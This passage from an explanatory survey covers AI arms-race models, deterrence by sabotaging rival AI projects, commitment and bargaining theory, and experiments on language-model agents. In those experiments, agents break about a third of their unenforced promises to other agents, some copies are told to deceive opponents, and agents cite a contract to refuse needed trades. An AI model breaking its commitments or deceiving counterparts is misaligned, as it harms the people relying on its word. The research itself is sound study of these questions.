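In most of these models, each side chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to. At intermediate hazard levels, either pattern can last.

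Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and that safety advances at half the speed of the race. Slowing to the pace of safety would cut their profit growth by 5 percentage points. In the simplest version of the model, where the hazard is constant, both firms gain from slowing if racing carries more than a 5 per cent annual hazard of disaster.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could not respond, so learning about a rival could only change how much risk they took. Real developers make choices repeatedly, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's account of transparency. But their model has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety research.

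Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons for haste. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning the prize, and it bears only part of the danger it adds. In Gan's baseline, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 per cent. Removing the contest for the prize first would eliminate more than 90 per cent of that difference in risk. The share depends on which cause is removed first, and the average over the two orders is 65 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and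 set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce such a race. The results therefore show what would follow from a race that fast, but they are not evidence that one is under way.

### How large a six-month lead can become

A lead matters to a rival state mainly if it can turn into dominance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, when capabilities were advancing at what they call a digestible pace. They doubt either country will pull far ahead, because progress may stay gradual and China could probably steal the files that contain a finished model.

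If AI speeds up AI research, a constant lag in time can become a growing gap in capability. Gan's baseline measures capability on an index from 0 to 1, and research with the same computing power goes ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly six months later. After six months, the leader is at 0.10 and the rival at 0. After a year, the leader is at 0.29 and the rival at 0.10. After 18 months, the leader reaches 1 and the rival is at 0.29. The same six-month lag would matter much less if research accelerated more slowly.

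Forecasters disagree about how quickly fully automated AI research would lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that most projections allow months or years, while one critic they answer thinks days or weeks are possible. Whether rivals would have time to respond depends on how long it takes.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, rivals would disable its project before it succeeded. They expect this threat to deter states from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities.

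Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a state practising it strikes first, to prevent a shift in power, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack. This is a limited form of the preventive war that Fearon and Powell explained. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that frontier AI is an easy target because it depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and laboratories with lax security.

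The plan needs a line that a state can't cross unnoticed. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, objects that the line couldn't be drawn any later, and that developers approach it in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A foreign government would have to judge from outside what even a model's makers find hard to predict. Jason Ross Arnold raises a similar worry in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

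Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But a gradual rise in the share of research that AI does is not obvious in the way that a national blackout is. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to lead states to accept inspections, which would make more precise lines possible. MIRI points out that this is circular if a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Espionage could solve this problem if it provided enough information before inspections began.

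Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed. For example, suppose a successful programme is worth 100 and sabotage works 80 per cent of the time. Continuing is worth 20 on average and halting is worth nothing, so the threat of sabotage deters the state only if the attempt itself has downsides greater than 20.

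Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival's project, because it would slow the project down, force its owner to spend on protection and reveal how determined the owner is. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it is a much weaker claim than saying sabotage would keep the peace.

The target might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to attack would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which at least lets states escalate gradually. They add that the attacker can stay anonymous, since an attack can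 disable a project without the target knowing who was responsible. But anonymity conflicts with gradual escalation, because the early steps are meant to warn the target that a particular rival is losing patience. An attacker that identifies itself to send this warning risks retaliation.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres. Other states could see these steps more easily and would have more time to act, but some of AI's benefits would come later.

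### The case for racing

Some Americans concluded that the safest course was to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance. That year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority, and a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Fudenberg and Koh report that by September 2026 Amodei was advocating slower development.

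The race models give this case some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' version with full information, the leader takes more safety precautions as its lead grows, so a country far ahead would have room to be careful. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might protect such a lead by hardening its data centres, hiding its progress and committing to massive retaliation against sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

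In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind such a race also make it self-defeating. If the first superintelligence would give its builder dominance, a rival that saw itself losing would have reason to attack. It would hold back only if it didn't understand the stakes, in which case there would be no reason to race, if it didn't know how close the leader was, which is unlikely with a project this large, or if it still expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for precautions. The rival might spy instead of attacking, but that wouldn't make racing a better plan, because successful spying would let the rival keep up and failed spying might lead it to use force.

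Winning the race would bring further dangers. Only a very sudden jump in capability could produce dominance over every other army and AI system, and a sudden jump leaves the least time to learn how to control the AI. If people did manage to control it, the few in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so an American project meant to defend democracy could end democracy in the United States.

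This reasoning works against people who expect superintelligence to bring sudden dominance. As Katzke and Futerman recognise, it is weaker against someone who wants a general technological lead and expects gradual progress. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which the trust each state needs depends on the payoffs. In their table, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same.

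In another of their examples, which is far less encouraging, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one. The example leaves out war and the concentration of power. If those dangers raised the total risk of racing to 40 per cent, 60 per cent confidence would be enough. Katzke and Futerman say that inspections need not be perfect, which is true in all these cases, but a 90 per cent requirement leaves little room for error.

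States could also make losing the race less harmful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that the United States need not join an all-out race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. In the two-developer example, greater resilience would raise the value of a rival's win from 20 towards 60, which makes mutual care stable without any threat. But this approach conflicts with MAIM, under which states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

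## Threats, promises and binding commitments between AI systems

Deterrence by sabotage rests on a threat, and mutual restraint rests on promises. Both are subject to the commitment problem described earlier.

A threat is an announcement that one party will harm another unless the other complies, even though doing the harm would also hurt the party making the threat. A promise is an announcement that one party will help another even though helping would leave it worse off. A party that follows through bears this loss when its threat fails or its promise works. If the party would benefit from the act anyway, the announcement is only a warning or a forecast, and no one needs to commit to anything.

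*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the advertisements would bring Alice $150 in new business, she would run them anyway, so her statement would be a warning rather than a threat. Her offer not to run them would then be a promise, because keeping it would cost her $50. Bob's AI agent gets the same message whether Alice is threatening or warning him, and can tell which only if it knows what the advertisements are worth to her.

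Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from acting, and extortion uses one to make someone hand something over. A simple test to tell them apart is whether giving in leaves the target with less than before. A state that calls off an invasion keeps its own territory, so the threat that stopped it was deterrence. A state that gives up a province to avoid bombing has less, so it suffered extortion. An employer that raises wages to avoid a strike also has less, so the test counts the strike threat as extortion, but few people would call it that, because workers are free to withhold their labour.

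MAIM is even harder to classify as deterrence or extortion. A state that halts its AI project keeps everything it has but loses what it expected to gain, and its rivals would say it was never entitled to gain that at their expense. Payoffs don't show who is entitled to what, so an AI agent with orders to respect deterrence and refuse extortion would also need a view about rights. The distinction matters even if nobody carries out a threat, because a credible threat worsens the target's disagreement point.

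### Winning by giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain from an irreversible commitment, as *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel gets a payoff of 5, the highest in the game, because the other driver has to swerve.

Suppose that before play, each side chooses whether to bind itself or wait, without seeing the other's choice. If only one binds itself, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both do, they crash and get 0. If both wait, they play ordinary Chicken, and in the equilibrium where each chooses at random they average 1.67. Binding is better against a side that waits (5 rather than 1.67) and worse against a side that binds itself (0 rather than 1), so the earlier choice is also a game of Chicken. In its random equilibrium, each side binds itself with probability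 10/13. Compared with ordinary Chicken, the chance of a crash rises from 44 to 62 per cent and each side's average falls from 1.67 to 1.15, so both are worse off when both can bind themselves, even though each would like to be the only one able to.

### Races to commit first

One side can commit early enough that the other sees the commitment in time to yield. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worried that this leads to a race to commit first. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and so don't care whether someone's past malice produced their present options. Such an agent yields to anyone who has already committed, because refusing would only make things worse. The agent and those it deals with therefore each have reason to commit first.

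Kokotajlo fears that agents in this position will commit too soon, sometimes with disastrous results. For example, two AI systems might each be able to lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes a day, both can lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done, and the demands add up to 120 per cent. Kokotajlo called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, but by September 2020 he thought the problem was one of the most important to think about.

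A capable agent might refuse to reward whoever commits first. In Chicken, it could respond to a committed opponent by yielding just under 60 per cent of the time. Committing would then earn the opponent an average of just under 3, which is no better than if both had yielded. But this policy deters only opponents who learn of it before they commit, and the agent crashes more than 40 per cent of the time against anyone who commits regardless. The two sides also need the same idea of a fair result.

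*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligence could protect itself from an opponent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the opponent. If both sides do this, however, they can still make incompatible demands. In April 2025 the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made a narrower claim instead, that the method would stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. A compulsory delay before commitments take effect would also help, since each side could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. But someone would have to enforce the delay, and the parties might then compete to decide last.

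### Programs that read each other

A commitment to hold firm whatever happens is dangerous because it ignores what the other side does. It would be safer to commit to restraint if the other side has done the same, but then each commitment refers to the other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized such commitments. Each principal submits a program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and the programs then choose the moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither principal can gain by replacing its own.

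*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's example, a program nicknamed CliqueBot. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not. In the hospital game, if the hospital and the insurer both submit CliqueBot, both programs choose restraint and each side earns 3. If the hospital submits any other program, the insurer's CliqueBot will be aggressive, and the hospital will get at most 1. Neither side gains by switching, so restraint is stable, unlike in the original game.

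CliqueBot is brittle because it requires an exact match. If the hospital's programmers rename a variable or add a blank line, the two programs will no longer match and both will be aggressive. Rival organisations would have to agree on the precise text in advance.

In 2014 Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues replaced the comparison with a proof search. Their program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The other program's wording no longer matters, and no program can exploit theirs as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

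Two such programs will cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make S true. The proof system can establish this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues note that Critch and colleagues later showed the same for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is large enough.

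Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version simulates the other program instead of proving things about it. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would contain another. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating without simulating anything with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying what it does. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations runs for 20 levels on average before one cooperates without simulating, and every level above copies it, so both programs cooperate. In the hospital game, a program that was always aggressive would get 5 from this opponent 5 per cent of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 it could have got from restraint.

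These repairs work better in theory than in open competition. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to verify arbitrary programs written by an adversary. In a 2013 tournament that gave such programs each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

Reading each other's code also doesn't settle which agreement the parties reach. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each party gets at least what it can secure alone. In Chicken, both sides could get 3, or one could get 5 and the other 1, so the two principals may submit programs that require different outcomes. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that readable code can also encourage aggressive commitments.

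### Revealing a secret on conditions

Two programs that can read each other's code can still lack the facts they need to reach a deal. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton let a program reveal private information only if the recipient has committed to respond in a certain way.

In the earlier example of A and B, B's cost of fighting was either 10 or 40, A could not tell which, and A's best demand led to a fight whenever the cost was 10. Suppose B could prove that its cost was 10 by showing its war plans, but A could use the plans to raise its own chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8. Fighting would then be worth 10 to B instead of 30, and A could demand 90. B therefore keeps the plans secret, and the two sides fight.

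With conditional disclosure, B's program shows the plans only if A's program is bound to demand 65 after seeing them. B keeps 35, which is more than the 30 it expects from fighting, and A gets 65 instead of 50. If B's cost is 40, it has no such plans to show, so A can keep demanding nearly everything. The deal needs A's commitment because B would not have given proof without it, and A would not have lowered its demand without proof, since it might have been giving money away to a weak B.

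DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, programs of this kind can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. But B must be able to prove the fact in question. B may be able to prove what a database contains, but can hardly prove how much a government minds losing soldiers. A must also be unable to use the secret for anything else, which is easier to arrange when A is a program that someone can delete than when A is a human general.

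### Safe Pareto improvements

Parties may also fail to agree because they don't know what would happen without an agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each leaves the decision to an expert commission, which chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, and the remaining choice of whether to demand the desert is a game much like Chicken. If both demand it, the countries fight a devastating war.

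The countries can improve on this by changing the commissions' instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, so each must either send its leader to claim the desert or give up the claim. Each must also consider a clash between the two leaders as bad as the war, perhaps because its pay depends on avoiding such a clash. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country has given the same ones, since otherwise either could cheat by sending troops.

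The commissions now face the same strategic problem as before. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both will now send their leaders instead, and the countries will have a harmless quarrel rather than a war. Every other outcome is as good for both countries as the one it replaces. This is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that each party does at least as well as it would have by default. The countries don't have to estimate how likely war was to know this.

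Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt. A commission may be bolder if it knows that a clash of leaders is harmless, unless the clash leaves the commission itself worse off. There may also be several safe improvements that favour different countries. Choosing among them is another bargaining problem, though a milder one, since every option is at least as good as the default.

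*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method to parties that can pay each other. In its version of Chicken, each player may expect to win 5 and so reject a coin toss between the two uneven outcomes, which is worth only 3. The second player also has a third option, to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, so the second would never choose it unprompted. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and bind themselves to act on the result.

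| What the players write | Payoffs in ordinary play | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives it 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so neither player has a reason to choose differently than it would without the agreement. The agreement makes crashes less frequent but does not eliminate them.

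All this requires strong commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe improvements that need only commitments others can check afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) builds the improvement into programs that read each other's code. If their default choices would clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both, provided both contain a clause to do so.

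### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats, and one party can adopt it alone. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat would cost her the same to carry out and has the same effect on Bob's agent, but carrying it out would not harm Bob's business. Alice is no worse off than before, whereas she would be if Bob's agent refused all threats. Bob also doesn't have to judge how strong her position is.

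The surrogate goal fails unless Alice believes that Bob's agent cares equally about the harmless threat and the harmful one. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could make his agent slightly more likely to resist the harmful one, but this could backfire if Alice never noticed the surrogate goal. The agent may still give up the market, because a surrogate goal reduces only the damage from threats that fail.

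Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could take on such a goal. They assembled 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured how often a model gave in. Describing the goal in the prompt worked poorly. Two other methods made models respond to money-burning threats in nearly the same way as they usually respond to ordinary ones. The first was further training on examples. In the second, the model detected a money-burning threat, translated it into the ordinary threat and then answered the translation in a fresh context.

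The three-step procedure had fewer side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the models with further training. The experiment used models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It also had no live opponent choosing which threat to make, so it doesn't show that a real threatener would believe in the goal or switch to the harmless threat.

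### Agents that read strategies and write contracts

Language models can read an opponent's strategy and judge how it will behave, though less exactly than the proof-based programs do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84 per cent of the time even after the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

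Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other and revise them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some copies had instructions to avoid deception, some to use it where it helped, and others only to maximise their own score. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. Readable code made cooperation possible but did not reliably favour it. When they simulated a population in which successful types spread, either honest or deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, while score-maximisers won in a game about collecting coins.

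Glass used nine strategies written as short texts in ordinary English instead of code. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair and decided whether one player would share a sum of money with the other or keep it. Mirror, a strategy that shares with anyone who would share with it, came first with 59.1 points, and the strategy that always kept the money came last with 40.4. When two Mirrors were paired, mutual sharing and mutual refusal were both consistent with the strategy, and the model chose sharing. Their cooperation therefore depended on which outcome the model chose, whereas Löb's theorem guarantees it for proof-based programs.

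Contracts have worked better. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. Scores ran from 0 for universal defection to 100 for full cooperation. The models averaged 7 without help, 59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, 70 when they could hand their moves to a third party with a published plan, and 80 when they could propose, vote on and sign binding contracts for payments. In theory, each of these three arrangements can sustain full cooperation, so the differences between their scores come from how well the models used them.

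The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56, with wide variation between games. Tewolde and colleagues observed that Claude was sometimes too generous. Overly generous contracts are bad for the principal whose agent signs them, even if the group as a whole does well.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (July 2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested agents that had to work out the terms in conversation. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they needed each other's help. Each earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. They could promise to pay for each other's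 later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Across six models, the agents broke 32 per cent of them, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

Before play, the agents could also negotiate a contract. In one version, a judge model turned the agreed terms into structured data that the game enforced automatically. In another, the conversation served as the contract, and the judge decided at each move whether it applied. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with the automatic version and only 46 per cent with the conversational one. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but usually not enough to finish, so the agents still needed extra trades. They made fewer of these with the conversational version, often citing the contract as a reason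 to refuse.

On boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not, the automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. The stronger agents did not use their advantage to get better terms, and often settled for an equal exchange. By contrast, under a third kind of contract, which shared out points at the end, only one player was to receive anything from the other on 39 per cent of these boards. Most models played each of the 80 boards once per contract type, and only against themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a shrewder one.

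### What real systems could use now

Payment contracts are the commitment device closest to ordinary use. Companies can already use courts, escrow and software that releases money when a condition is met. Their agents only need to agree on terms that an outsider can check, and Wyse and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to write those terms in a form a computer can execute. These contracts work less well for promises about effort or good faith, which are hard to observe.

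Two firms could also use something like CliqueBot if they ran the same open model with the same published instructions. Each would need evidence that the other's live system matched the published one, and assurance that the other would not swap it later. Proof-based commitments suit short, simple programs better than language models, whose behaviour is much harder to derive from their internal workings. Simulation would be easier, because a firm could let a rival run a copy of its negotiating agent beforehand. But the agent might behave differently if it recognised a test, and the rival could run the copy thousands of times to find the lowest price it would accept.

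Developers could already use the three-step procedure to give an agent a surrogate goal, but they have no established way to convince an opponent that the goal is genuine. Conditional disclosure has the same problem, so it works only for facts that someone can certify, such as a bank balance. Even payment contracts are much weaker between states, because no court can make a government pay.

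## How to divide the gains of an agreement

Parties that can commit to a deal still have to choose which one. In the earlier dispute over a stake of 100, A and B both preferred any split that gave A between 50 and 70 over fighting, but this gave them no reason to choose 55 rather than 65. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes such a problem with two elements, the set of payoff pairs that the parties can reach by agreeing and the disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the reachable pairs for each such problem.

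### Three solutions to one problem

Suppose a drug company and a weather service can jointly rent 100 hours on a supercomputer that neither can afford alone. An hour is worth 1 to the drug company and 0.5 to the weather service, which has work for at most 80 hours. They can't pay each other. If *u*<sub>1</sub> is the drug company's payoff and *u*<sub>2</sub> the weather service's, they can reach any pair for which

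*u*<sub>1</sub>/100 + *u*<sub>2</sub>/50 ≤ 1 and *u*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 40

Without a deal, each party gets 0. Three well-known solutions divide the hours differently. In the table, *d* is a party's disagreement payoff, and *b* is the most it could get from a deal that leaves the other party no worse off than it would be without one. Here *b* is 100 for the drug company and 40 for the weather service.

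| Solution | Rule | Payoffs | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximise (*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) | 50, 25 | 50, 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Make (*u* − *d*)/(*b* − *d*) the same for both, and as large as possible | 55.6, 22.2 | 55.6, 44.4 |
| Egalitarian | Make *u* − *d* the same for both, and as large as possible | 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 66.7 |

Nash did not simply propose multiplying the gains. He started from four requirements, or axioms, and proved that only this rule meets them all:

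- Pareto optimality: the chosen deal leaves no room for a Pareto improvement.
- Symmetry: parties in interchangeable positions get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's payoffs doesn't change the deal.
- Contraction independence: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one does not, it remains the choice.

The supercomputer example shows how the proof works. If we measure the drug company's payoff in units of 50 and the weather service's in units of 25, Nash's deal becomes (1, 1). Without the 80-hour limit, the parties could reach any two payoffs that add up to at most 2. Their positions would be interchangeable, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would require (1, 1). The 80-hour limit removes some deals but not (1, 1), so by contraction independence (1, 1) remains the choice. By scale invariance, the choice in the original units is (50,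 25).

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not lose from new deals that leave the other's best payoff unchanged. They did so partly because Nash's rule can make a party worse off when new deals become possible. Suppose the best available deals at first lie on a straight line from (0, 40) to (60, 20) and another from there to (100, 0). Nash's rule picks (60, 20). Then the parties find a better way to schedule the machine, which makes all the deals in the main example possible. Neither party's best possible payoff has changed, but under Nash's rule the drug company's payoff falls from 60 to 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises both payoffs slightly, from (54.5, 21.8) to (55.6, 22.2).

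Under the egalitarian solution, no party ever loses when more deals become available. This is not true of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If the weather service found work for all 100 hours, its best possible payoff would rise to 50, and the drug company's payoff would fall from 55.6 to 50. But the egalitarian solution is not scale invariant, as *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains. If the weather service's payoffs were recorded in units half as large, each hour would count as 1 and the egalitarian solution would give each side 50 hours, even though neither side's preferences had changed.

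If the parties can pay each other, all three solutions can give the same division. Suppose the payoffs are sums of money. The drug company can then use all 100 hours and pay the weather service 50, so that each gains 50. Compared with Nash's deal without payments, the drug company is no worse off and the weather service gets twice as much. Groups in conflict over territory or safety may be less willing to accept money.

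### Why parties invest in threats

Suppose the drug company can get 20 from a smaller computer while there is no deal. The disagreement point moves to (20, 0), and Nash's rule gives (60, 20) instead of (50, 25). In this example, the drug company's payoff under Nash's rule is 50 + *d*<sub>1</sub>/2 − *d*<sub>2</sub>, so it can gain either by improving its own position without a deal or by worsening the other side's. Starting from (0, 0) again, a threat that would lower the drug company's no-deal payoff by 10 and the weather service's by 20 moves the deal to (65, 17.5).

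*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's bargaining theory to such threats. Each party first binds itself to what it will do if talks fail, and they then divide the gains over the outcome those threats would produce. In theory they always agree, so neither has to carry out its threat. Nash's version requires binding threats, but *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) extended the reasoning to repeated dealings, where enforcement is much less of a problem.

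Preparing a threat can be wasteful even if nobody carries it out. Suppose the drug company can spend 6 to raise its disagreement payoff by 20, and the weather service can spend 3 to raise its own by 10. If both do so, the two changes cancel out and the deal is again (50, 25), but after their spending they keep only 44 and 22. Neither gains by stopping alone, because the drug company would then get 40 instead of 44, and the weather service 20 instead of 22. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and a different formula would not remove the incentive to prepare threats. If only the drug company prepares one, the disagreement point moves to (20, 0). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then also gives the company 60, and the egalitarian solution raises its payoff from 33.3 to 46.7.

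### Taking turns to make offers

Nash's axioms describe the result of bargaining but not the haggling that leads to it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled that process in 1982, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the model and its extensions. One party proposes how to divide a sum, set at 1. The other accepts or makes a counter-offer one round later, and they keep alternating with no limit on the number of rounds. Each party has a discount factor, the present value of receiving 1 a round later. Suppose it is 0.95 for party 1 and 0.90 for party 2, which is less patient.

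Let *x* be what party 1 gets when it proposes and *y* what party 2 gets when it proposes. Party 2 can refuse an offer and get *y* a round later, which is worth 0.90*y* now, so party 1 offers exactly that much. Party 2 reasons in the same way when it proposes. This gives two equations:

1 − *x* = 0.90*y* and 1 − *y* = 0.95*x*

Their solution is *x* = (1 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.69. Party 1 therefore proposes to keep 69 per cent, and party 2 accepts at once. If party 2 made the first proposal, party 1 would still get 65.5 per cent, so most of its advantage comes from its greater patience.

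No other outcome is possible if each party ignores threats that the other would be worse off carrying out. Suppose *M* is the most that party 1 could get when it proposes. When party 2's turn comes, it never has to concede more than 0.95*M*, so it can keep at least 1 − 0.95*M*. Party 1 must therefore offer it at least 0.90 × (1 − 0.95*M*) now, which means that *M* can't exceed 0.69. The same reasoning shows that party 1 can't get less than 0.69 either.

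As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and party 1's share approaches 67 per cent. Equally patient parties would split the sum evenly. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome approaches Nash's solution, whether the parties want to settle because they are impatient or because talks might break down. This gives some support to Nash's formula even if one doesn't find his axioms attractive.

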